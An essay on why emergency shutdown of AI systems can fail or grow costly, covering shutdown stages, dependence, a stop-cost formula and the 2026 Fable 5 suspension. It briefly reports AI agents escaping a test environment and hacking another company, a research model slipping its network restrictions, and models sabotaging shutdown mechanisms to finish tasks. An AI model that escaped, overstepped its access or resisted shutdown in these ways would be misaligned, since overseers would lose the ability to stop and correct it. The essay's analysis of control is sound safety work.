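# Dependence on AI and the security of its emergency shutdown

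## What a shutdown path is and how it can fail

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is a deliberate halt to its operation, usually at short notice, because someone believes the system is causing harm or soon will. People commonly call the means of doing this a "kill switch". Industry has long relied on such devices. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous.

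Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. In November a panel of experts advised California to let state officials order an immediate shutdown of systems they deem dangerous, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" in high-risk systems. The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, thinks the image of a button is misleading. A device that can halt a machine is of little use until someone has evidence of danger, has the right to act on it, and acts. The term "shutdown path" covers everything that must work for a stop to happen.

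For example, a company might run a large model on its own servers and sell access to it. Hospitals use the model to summarise patient records, banks use it to screen payments, and software firms let it write code and install that code on their customers' machines. If, after an update, some of the code contains a flaw that lets outsiders in, someone must stop the model. This involves six stages: detection, decision, authorisation, transmission, action and confirmation.

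### From alarm to confirmed stop

Detection turns records of what a system is doing into an alarm that names the system and the suspected harm. In the example, the first person to notice may well be an engineer at a software firm who sees odd code and doesn't know that another company's update caused it. Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face caught and ended the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could defend its own machines but could not have told anyone which system to switch off.

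An alarm can also be correct but come too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires detection and intervention to take less time than the AI system needs for any action that matters to safety. If they take longer, the paper proposes slowing the system down or holding back its outputs until the overseers catch up.

At the decision stage, someone responds to the alarm by deciding whether to stop and, if so, how much of the system to stop. The evidence is rarely complete by then. In its own research, OpenAI expects a team to pause the flagged activity unless the team can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This default matters because people hesitate. Airline pilots have the controls to abandon an unstable landing approach and are required to do so, yet Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they abandoned only about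 3% of unstable approaches.

Authorisation turns the decision into an order that the people and machines later in the path will accept as genuine. It fails when nobody knows who may give that order. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises, but does not answer, the question of whether the vendor or the bank's chief information officer should shut down a model that a bank bought as part of a payments package. Authorisation also fails when nobody checks who is giving the order. In a case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights to him.

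The next stage is transmission, which starts with one valid order and ends when that order has reached everyone and everything that must act on it. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control over a particular mechanism its "intervention owner". This may be the AI's developer, but it may also be the operator of a data centre or a network. Transmission fails if the order goes to the wrong owner, or if it goes to the right owner on a telephone number that nobody answers at night.

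Action is the step in which the delivered order halts the system. In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions around its training. A monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports the company's explanation that the automatic halt staff were counting on never came, and that this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

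OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job must obtain an ID. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor has instructed Control Room to end the job, the engine rejects the job's requests. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, so the stop does not depend on that code following an instruction.

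OpenAI's announcement, *Control Room*, promises a halt within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay arises because the engines store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start when the instruction arrives, not when a monitor first detects trouble, and that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results. If the figure holds up, the system fixes the action stage but doesn't help a reviewer who is unsure whether to send the instruction.

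A shutdown can cut off more users than intended, as well as stall. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

Confirmation establishes whether the activity has ended, using reports from the halted system and from whatever it was connected to. A common mistake is to check only the system that received the shutdown order. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and a quiet dashboard can suggest that the trouble is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. In the software firms'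 case, the flawed code stays on their customers' machines after the model that wrote it has stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of.

Real shutdowns do not always follow this order. An automatic cut-out combines decision and authorisation in a rule written months earlier, and it can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. People still have to do the work of those stages, but they do it earlier, when there is time to debate it.

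### False stops, failed stops and single points of failure

A failed stop is a needed shutdown that does not happen, comes too late or stops only part of the activity. OpenAI's September run, for example, was stopped too late. A false stop is a shutdown that should not have happened, whether caused by an error, an attack or a wrongful order. People can disagree in good faith about which shutdowns are false stops. The US government justified its June order by pointing to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm.

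Even the red button beside an escalator can go unused in an emergency or be pressed without one, as Perez shows. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had earlier kept its buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would stop escalators and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after caught clothing had strangled a rider.

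Perez had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. This is weak evidence of how often systems fail to stop when they should, compared with how often they are stopped needlessly, because the incidents come from a database of harms. Such a database is less likely to include a stop that worked early or one that only cut people off from a useful service. In some of the incidents, a stop would also have been impossible or not worthwhile.

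Some components can produce either error. Suppose the provider in the example lets one duty operator halt the model, or cancel a halt, with a single login. A thief who steals that login can switch the model off for every hospital and bank while nothing is wrong with it. The thief can also wait for a real emergency and cancel the halt. The login is a single point of failure, a component whose failure or capture alone defeats the whole system. It becomes more attractive to steal as the hospitals and banks depend more on the model.

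Designers can choose what happens when a component breaks. Control Room "fails closed", meaning that the inference engines deny every request if the service goes down, so a breakdown causes a false stop rather than a failed one. This seems sensible for research jobs, where a false stop mostly means lost work. A provider that made the same choice for a hospital's live service would be taking a larger risk. Failing closed also doesn't protect against the thief, because the thief has a working login.

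### How far the developer's order reaches

The provider in the example can at least reach its own model, because a hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls. Users connect over a network, so the provider can cut them off at its own end. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" for AI systems that stay inside data centres. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* is probably too optimistic in finding this reassuring because, it says, third-party data centres host nearly all current AI. A security executive interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists AI on phones, laptops and physical networks, all of which someone would have to find before shutting it down.

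An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numerical values set by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can switch off its own copies and withdraw the download, but it cannot control the copies other people already have. A remote off switch inside each copy would be a weak substitute, since it would work only if the device were connected and, as Mondaq observes, the owner had not disabled it.

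Control is divided differently for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending payments, over many steps. Perez separates the model inside an agent from the program around it. A model that "sends an email" only produces a request to send one, and the program that holds the email account carries it out. The program is ordinary software. Whoever controls its accounts can stop it by revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. These powers seldom belong to one party. The developer, the customer who deployed the agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop part of it. An agent may also have started other agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats a warning from the legal scholar Noam Kolt that stopping it may then require action against each of these sub-agents.

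The categories overlap, because an agent can run on a hosted model or an open-weight one. If the model is hosted, its provider can block the agent's next step, though tasks already scheduled may still run. If the model is open-weight, its developer may have no role in stopping the agent. Where a stop can be applied, from a user's account down to the chip, therefore matters as much as the order to stop.

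### When "off" is safe

All of this assumes that stopping is safe once the order arrives. That is true of a factory press, where cutting the power stops the press and keeps it from injuring the worker's hand. But a ventilator without power leaves a patient unable to breathe, and an airliner that depends on its flight-control computers cannot fly safely without them. Something else has to take over before anyone turns these machines off.

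Abruptly stopping a chemical plant can release the heat, pressure and reactive material that the running process keeps under control, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish a stop that cuts power immediately from one that winds the machine down before cutting power. The EU's AI Act refers to a system that can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez criticizes the Act for not defining that state.

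For AI the answer depends less on the model than on who is using it. Like the press, the servers endanger nobody by sitting idle, but the people who rely on the model may be at risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists, as one difficulty with off-switches, the need to hand critical tasks such as driving a car to another system after the shutdown. In the running example, the software firms lose some days of work, and the banks must hold payments back or let them through unscreened. The hospitals lose time if their doctors can still go to the full records. If they have reorganised their wards around the summaries and cut the staff who used to prepare them, shutting down the model is closer to switching off the ventilator. One order affects all three groups of customers in the same minute, and the provider may not know which of them can cope.

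A customer can also become more dependent on a model that stays the same. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but find it increasingly hard to do so because they have no workable alternative. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. If it does, the system may not continue with safety-relevant actions until the operator has restored the ability to stop it. A provider can apply this demanding rule to its own servers, but the dependence in the example grows inside hospitals and banks, where the provider cannot see it.

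Anyone who builds a shutdown path faces two problems. The first is that each service that comes to rely on the model increases the harm a shutdown would do, which makes the switch more valuable to an attacker and so more important to guard. The second is that the switch's holders must guard it without trusting the system it is meant to stop. That system may be writing the code that the shutdown path runs on or watching for the alarms, and in some of the experiments that Perez reviews, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

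## How reliance on AI makes stopping it costly

The stop cost of an AI system is the total harm that a shutdown does to its users and to the services that depend on it. It is close to zero for a new system, because users can still go back to what they used before. It grows as they give up the old way of working. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares the likely result with the internet, which has become essential to daily life and has "no simple off-switch". The paper suggests that AI systems might come to run energy grids, or hold so much unwritten know-how that replacing them would be difficult. People would hand over more and more tasks and might eventually lack the skills to take them back. Shutting the systems down would then be "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

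The comparison combines the claim that people can come to need a technology so badly that they will not turn it off with the claim that nobody is able to turn it off anyway. For hosted models, the first claim is plausible, but the second is mostly wrong.

### How reliance builds up

Skills lapse when people stop using them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to gradually hand work to AI because it is convenient, and then to have little reason to learn the work themselves. In the hospitals of the running example, a clerk who spent ten years summarising patient records could probably do it again next month, but one who arrived after the model did has never learned how. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on why AI systems may be hard to shut down, mentions a rough measure that software teams use for this kind of fragility. It is called the "bus factor", the number of people a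 bus would have to hit before a project lost knowledge it could not recover. Good teams raise the number by training colleagues and writing things down. When a model takes over a task, the number can fall to zero even if nobody leaves.

Manual procedures can disappear even where the skills survive. A hospital may still have doctors who can read a full patient record, but no time in the rota for them to do so and no agreed way of deciding which patients come first. Maintaining such a procedure means paying for staff, forms and practice that produce nothing on an ordinary day, which gives a firm higher costs than a competitor that doesn't maintain one. Hendrycks and colleagues liken companies that refuse to adopt AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms. The same competitive pressure applies to a company that adopts AI but wants to keep its manual procedures as a backup.

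The work may also change so much that the old method no longer works. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and infrastructure, built with AI's help, that become so complicated that only AI can run them. Suppose a bank used to have 50 people check suspicious payments by the end of the day. With an AI model it can check payments in seconds, so it promises customers instant transfers, and the number of transfers rises tenfold. Rehiring the 50 people would not be enough to replace the model, because they would have ten times as many payments to check and only seconds to check each one.

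Services that look separate can come to share a supplier. One hospital might buy its summaries directly from the model's provider, and another from a medical software company that uses the same model. If each hospital has named the other as its backup, neither will have a working backup when the model is shut down. Neither hospital was careless, and neither can find the problem by looking only at its own contracts.

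Reliance on AI can make an emergency shutdown less likely to work as well as more disruptive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that once AI is part of a power grid, many people may regard an easy way of turning it off as a "reliability hazard". That concern is reasonable, because an easy switch is also easy to press by mistake. But an operator who makes the switch harder to use to prevent accidental shutdowns also increases the risk that a deliberate one will fail.

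### What makes a system hard to unplug

Sourbut wrote the essay after a visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials asked whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The essay lists six properties, any one of which can make a system hard to stop. A system may become powerful too fast for anyone to react ("rapidity"), or people may not notice its power or its harmful effects until too late ("imperceptibility"). It may have many redundant parts, so that anyone trying to stop it must find and disable each one ("robustness"). Other things people value may depend on it ("dependence"). It may be able to resist, for example through weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection ("defence"), and it may copy itself or grow ("expansionism").

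Most of these properties make a shutdown less likely to work, whereas dependence gives people reasons not to attempt one that would work. Sourbut compares systems with this property to organisations that are "too big to fail", meaning that their failure would do great damage to others. The damage makes a shutdown less attractive to everyone, and the particular people who may lose a livelihood or a comfort have a reason to oppose it. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" in "can we just unplug it" is. Governments have struggled to agree on cutting fossil fuels even though the case for doing so is fairly clear, and Sourbut expects agreement to be harder where the danger is more ambiguous, as it is with AI.

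The essay also predicts that emotional attachment and concern for the welfare of AI systems will create perhaps as much pressure against unplugging AI as economic need. This adds a non-financial component to the stop cost. For example, a person who talks to a chatbot every evening loses something when it is shut down, even if another chatbot is available.

Making an AI service more robust also makes it harder to shut down, a dilemma that Sourbut does not claim to solve. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw, so they design services to keep running even if someone cuts the power to some of the machines. A hospital wants this from its model, but every spare server that keeps its summaries coming during an accident is another that a shutdown order has to reach. The conflict is manageable for a hosted model, whose provider controls all the spare servers, and much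 worse for an open-weight one.

Sourbut proposes two remedies for dependence. Society can avoid relying on unproven AI systems that are becoming more capable, or it can plan ways to relieve the harm when a shutdown becomes necessary. The competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe makes reliance harder to avoid. Sourbut notes that developers also benefit from reliance when they compete for market share.

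### How far the internet comparison holds

In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to cut their connections to the rest of the world. Nearly all of them obeyed within hours, and most of the country stayed offline for five days. The OECD estimated that this directly cost at least $90 million, or about $18 million a day. That figure covers the blocked internet and telecommunications services but not the losses of businesses that depended on them, such as call centres, online shops and tourism firms, so the full cost of the shutdown was higher, perhaps by a lot.

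Egypt's internet was fairly simple to shut down because a small number of companies carried the country's traffic, and all of them needed the government's permission to operate. The cost did not prevent the shutdown. Mubarak's government was fighting for survival, and Egypt's businesses and their customers bore most of the $90 million. Dependence on a technology may not protect it from being turned off if the people who give the order do not bear most of the cost.

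The worldwide internet is much closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. It consists of tens of thousands of networks under separate owners in nearly every country, and no company or government can order all of them to stop. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines a global internet shutdown as one possible response to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. The other two options he considers are detonating a nuclear weapon in space, so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below, and using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. He chose measures that someone could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

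Tiger Brokers' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* reports that he assessed all three unfavourably. According to this summary, the internet's distributed structure makes a complete shutdown nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences, and the AI tools might become a new threat that nobody controls. It concludes that prevention matters most because reliable circuit breakers do not exist.

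Vermeer's scenario begins after the ordinary shutdown path has failed. The AI no longer runs on servers that its developer controls, so anyone who wants to stop it has to attack the internet, which everyone else is using too. The stop cost is then the harm from losing the internet, whatever the AI itself was worth. A hosted model, by contrast, has one provider, and a handful of companies supply the most capable models, so a single decision can remove one from every country within hours. When Egypt shut down its internet in 2011, its neighbours stayed online, but a hosted model's foreign customers lose it at the same moment as its domestic ones.

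Hosted models resemble the internet in how much people depend on them, but the comparison is misleading about control, because a hosted model's operator can switch it off. The difficulty is being willing to do so. The comparison fits open-weight models better, because their copies have many owners. Hendrycks and colleagues point to illegal websites and Bitcoin, which authorities cannot permanently shut down because many people are invested in keeping them going.

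### When a stop is worth its cost

That willingness can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if it keeps running, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *C* be the stop cost and *e* the effectiveness of the stop, meaning the share of the harm that it would prevent. If nobody stops the system, the expected loss is *pH*. If somebody does, the loss is the stop cost plus whatever harm still gets through, or *C* + (1 − *e*)*pH*. Stopping is the better choice when

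*C* + (1 − *e*)*pH* < *pH*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eH*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the possible harm is $100 billion and the stop would prevent all of it, a stop cost of $1 billion gives a threshold of 1%. At a stop cost of $20 billion the threshold is 20%. A less effective stop needs stronger evidence, as these figures for the same $100 billion harm show:

| Stop cost | Threshold if the stop prevents all the harm | Threshold if it prevents half |
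|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 5% | 10% |
| $20 billion | 20% | 40% |
| $60 billion | 60% | 120%, so never worthwhile |

Suppose the evidence points to a 5% chance of a disaster that would cause $100 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion. An official should order the shutdown if it would cost $1 billion, but not if it would cost $20 billion because society relies more on the model. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but at the higher cost the official has to wait for better evidence, which may arrive at the same time as the harm.

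This is the main reason for thinking that dependence makes AI less safe, but it is incomplete because reliance can also increase *H*, the harm that a stop would prevent. A coding model that works on a million machines can do more damage than one that works on a thousand. If the stop cost rises from $1 billion to $20 billion while *H* rises from $100 billion to $2 trillion, the threshold stays at 1%. The threshold rises only when the stop cost grows proportionally faster than *H*.

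Whether the cost of stopping a model or the danger of running it grows faster probably depends on the kind of danger. If the model writes flawed code, each new customer adds to both. If the danger is that a criminal will use it to break into computers, one criminal with one account may be enough. Another thousand hospitals using the model for patient summaries would then add a great deal to the cost of stopping it and almost nothing to the danger. Dependence raises the threshold for stopping most when the people who rely on a system have little to do with the people who might misuse it.

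The cost of a stop also depends on how long it lasts. In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals each lose $100,000 a day without the model, so a one-day stop costs $100 million and a ten-day stop costs $1 billion. If nine in ten of them have a working fallback that covers the whole loss, those costs fall to $10 million and $100 million. A short pause to investigate can therefore make sense on evidence that would not justify a long shutdown. Real losses are unlikely to grow this steadily, because a hospital may get through the first day on goodwill and overtime but run out of both by the fourth.

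None of the four quantities is easy to estimate, and the probability may be the hardest, since there is no record of how often a new kind of accident happens. The formula also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, but the person deciding may count only some of them. For example, a provider might expect to lose $1 billion in revenue from a shutdown and to be made by the courts to pay for 2% of a $100 billion disaster. If it counts only its own losses, its threshold is 50%, although the threshold for society might be far lower. A government can be too ready to shut a system down if the stop cost falls on foreigners or on its political opponents.

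Operators of these systems may have to make this calculation often. RAND (2026) expects AI misbehaviour, from minor mistakes to incidents that cause physical damage, to become a permanent risk for businesses and countries. Most incidents will be too small to justify switching off a widely used model. A $1 billion shutdown is not worthwhile to prevent $10 million of harm, even if the harm is certain. A provider whose only option is a complete shutdown will therefore tend to let small harms continue. It needs narrower shutdown options that cost less.

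At the other extreme, the formula helps to explain why Vermeer's options look so poor yet remain worth studying. Losing the internet would do enormous damage, and a shutdown that missed part of it might prevent little of the harm. But if the alternative is the end of human civilisation, *H* is so large that even a drastic and unreliable measure could pass the test at a modest probability. The measure would fail if its effectiveness were very low or if it threatened to cause a catastrophe of its own.

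### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US government order led it to withdraw both. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strict safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive security work. According to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers found and reported a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards.

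Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic received. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays a report by the news site Axios in which an unnamed source said that officials called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. The same report says the Commerce Department's letter arrived by 5:30pm. The accounts are compatible if the 1pm call was a demand and the 5:21pm letter was the legal order. That seems the most likely reading, although the evidence for the call is one anonymous source. Verdict dates the order to Thursday, which is probably a mistake, because the letter bears Friday's date.

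The main demand in the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details. The same article reports that export control experts doubted whether the law covers models that customers use remotely.

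The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. An American citizen in Ohio could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

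The sorting was even harder when customers had built the model into their own products. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the restrictions could apply to any internal tool or automated agent that sent requests to the models, as well as to people who logged in directly. The provider sees a request from a company's software but may not know which employee caused it. The stop cost of the order therefore included losses to American users whom the government did not want to cut off. A provider that could distinguish between its users could obey such an order with smaller losses, but it would first have to collect and check sensitive information about all of them.

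The shutdown took several hours. Willison (2026), a software developer, still had access at 9:01pm Eastern time, after Anthropic had announced the suspension. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied shortly before 9:58pm, but the request at 9:59pm failed, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. He got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Other customers may have lost access at different times, but Willison had less than five hours after the directive to prepare.

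All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer who had used Opus 4.8 the week before could switch back if their software allowed it. The National Law Review warned of systems that adopt the newest model automatically. Such a system could have become dependent on Fable 5 without anyone deciding that it should. The Review advised companies to check model names, routing rules and fallback settings for any remaining connection to the suspended models.

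Nobody has convincingly estimated the suspension's cost in dollars. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls it "commercially costly" and cites critics who thought it gave Chinese developers valuable time, but gives no figure. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The model had been public for three days, so this is more likely the number of people who could use it than the number who had come to rely on it.

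Other announcements by Anthropic give a better idea of how reliance on its models is growing. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, plans to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and government. DXC Technology plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines use. These are plans rather than measurements of use, but they show how a bank or an airline can come to depend on a model through a supplier, without dealing with the model's developer.

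On June 26 the government let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it removed the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1, but only in Anthropic's own products. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter in which Lutnick said the company had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones.

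The stop still caused problems for some users after the service returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. The company said the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more legitimate programming work. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and had become worse at coding.

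In the formula's terms, Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about *e* and *H*, and hardly about the stop cost. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same software flaws, attackers could switch to those models, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little of the harm. The effectiveness *e* was then close to zero and the threshold impossibly high. The government's stated fear of foreign military intelligence implied a much larger *H*, and perhaps a belief that the bypass could lead to abilities that other models lacked. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Outsiders cannot settle which side was right without the government's evidence, but Anthropic's argument about other models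 is specific, and the government has not publicly answered it.

### Whether substitutes keep the cost small

The suspension gives some support to the view that fears about the cost of stopping AI are exaggerated. Two of the world's most capable models became unavailable with a few hours' warning, and most of their users could switch to an older model from the same company or a similar one from a competitor. A market with several suppliers may keep the cost of stopping any one of them low, even if people depend heavily on AI in general.

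The case is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Fable 5 was three days old and hardly anyone had dismissed staff, abandoned a procedure or redesigned a service because of it. The stop cost of a model that hospitals have used for three years could be quite different, even if an equally good substitute exists. A hospital cannot safely switch until someone has checked that the new model's summaries are accurate and that the hospital's software can read them. The substitute's provider might also lack the computing capacity to take on all the displaced customers on the same evening.

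A substitute for an AI system is least useful when both fail at the same time. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people for several hours. The models had not failed, and their developers are competitors, but users reached both through Cloudflare. A month earlier, a failure at Amazon's cloud business brought down many online services at once, including the AI search engine Perplexity. Reports of such outages record how long a service was unavailable, but estimating its stop cost also requires knowing who relied on it, because an hour without a chatbot barely affects a student but may do serious harm to a payments company.

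Buying the same model through several cloud companies guards against a failure at one of them, but not against an order to the model's developer. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst whom InfoCom cites, drew this lesson from the June suspension and described access to advanced models as "conditional infrastructure". Customers who had arranged access to Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost it through all three at the same time.

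A government order to several developers at once could take away the substitutes too, but only if it withdrew models already in wide use. An American order would still have trouble reaching Chinese models. In June, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request, but older models kept running, so nobody lost an existing fallback. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would halt all new releases, but this warning also concerned only future models. A simultaneous withdrawal is possible, but nothing in the June episode shows that it is likely. Shared infrastructure is a more immediate concern because it has already failed.

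Substitutes can also reduce the benefit of a stop. If a hospital can move to another model, so can a criminal who was using the first one to break into computers. Suppose that good substitutes reduce the cost of a stop from $20 billion to $2 billion, but also reduce the harm it would prevent from $100 billion to $10 billion. The threshold stays at 20%. Anthropic described roughly this situation in June.

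When only one model is dangerous, for example because of a faulty update or because an agent has begun to act against its instructions, customers can leave the danger behind by moving to a competitor. Having a substitute then makes the shutdown less disruptive without making it less effective. A second supplier is therefore worth paying for, provided that it does not have the same flaw or run on the same cloud. An attacker who wanted a shutdown to hurt as many people as possible would also start by finding out what the two suppliers share.

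## Why an off switch attracts attackers

Around 2010, energy companies in Europe and North America began replacing household electricity meters with smart meters that they could control over a network. Each smart meter contained a switch that could cut off the home's supply. The companies wanted the switch mainly for billing. A British supplier used to need a court order and a home visit to move a customer who had stopped paying onto a prepayment meter, and its staff sometimes faced violence on these visits. With a smart meter, it could make the change from an office.

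*Who controls the off switch?* (2010), by the Cambridge University computer scientists Anderson and Fuloria, argued that interrupting a country's electricity is the ideal cyberattack, because nearly everything else soon stops too. Before remote switches, an attacker had to damage power stations, transmission lines or substations. In 1996 the IRA planned to blow up transformers at three of the substations that supply London, but the plot failed because a senior IRA commander was a British agent. Remote switches in meters would let someone cut off the same homes without going near a substation. The paper's announcement on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper put the number of British meters due for replacement at 47 million.

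An attacker would need to get hold of commands, software or cryptographic keys. The obvious command is the one that disconnects a home, but Anderson and Fuloria noticed that others have the same effect. Raising the price of electricity far enough, for example, would quickly use up a prepaying customer's credit. A supplier also has to be able to update its meters' software remotely, and a bad update can disable a meter as thoroughly as a command to switch off. The keys are secret numbers that a company uses to sign its messages so that meters accept them as genuine, so anyone who steals a key can send commands in the company's name. *Smart meter security* (2011), a follow-up survey by Anderson and Fuloria, adds that an attacker might manage without the keys, since a modern meter can support as many as 200 instructions and some combinations may have unintended effects.

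In the worst case they describe, an attacker takes over the central system that controls the meters, switches off tens of millions of them, and then changes their keys so that the suppliers cannot switch them on again. Electricians would have to bypass the meters house by house. Some people would die from cold, from failed medical equipment, or while trying to reconnect their own supply. The 2011 survey estimates that replacing 100 million European meters would cost perhaps $20 billion and take five years. A supplier could also cause much of this by accident, with a faulty update.

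### How to guard a switch that nobody needs in a hurry

The simplest protection Anderson and Fuloria proposed was a delay. If a meter had to warn the customer fourteen days before changing to prepayment, a mass attack through that function would become obvious before it took effect. They also liked the button on existing prepayment meters that releases a small reserve of electricity after the credit runs out. A general emergency "on" switch would be unsuitable, because criminals could use the same weakness to steal electricity.

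For recovery, they borrowed from the command of nuclear weapons, where designers worry about losing the people who hold the codes as well as about theft of the codes. If a thief had one supplier's key, another supplier could take over the first supplier's meters, but only if a third company or the regulator agreed. The regulator's equipment might allow only a few thousand takeovers a day, so that a thief could not use the procedure to spread the attack. Each meter would also recognise a backup key that its maker kept offline, perhaps in a bank vault.

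They preferred to avoid compulsory disconnection where possible. During a shortage, a supplier could raise a household's price from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours and let the household decide what to turn off. This would remove much of the need for a remote switch and much of the opportunity to abuse one.

Regulators mostly kept the switch and tried to protect it. The US standards agency NIST published voluntary security guidelines for smart grids later in 2010. In 2012 the European Commission recommended that smart meters have, at minimum, secure communications and either remote on/off control or a way of limiting the supply. Britain sends meter commands through a central communications company and involved its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, in the security design. An order to disconnect a home needs the supplier's digital signature and a separate authentication code from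 the central company, which also holds back commands when a supplier sends unusually many. The system also has a recovery procedure with reserve keys. These measures resemble what Anderson and Fuloria proposed, though it is hard to say how much influence their proposals had.

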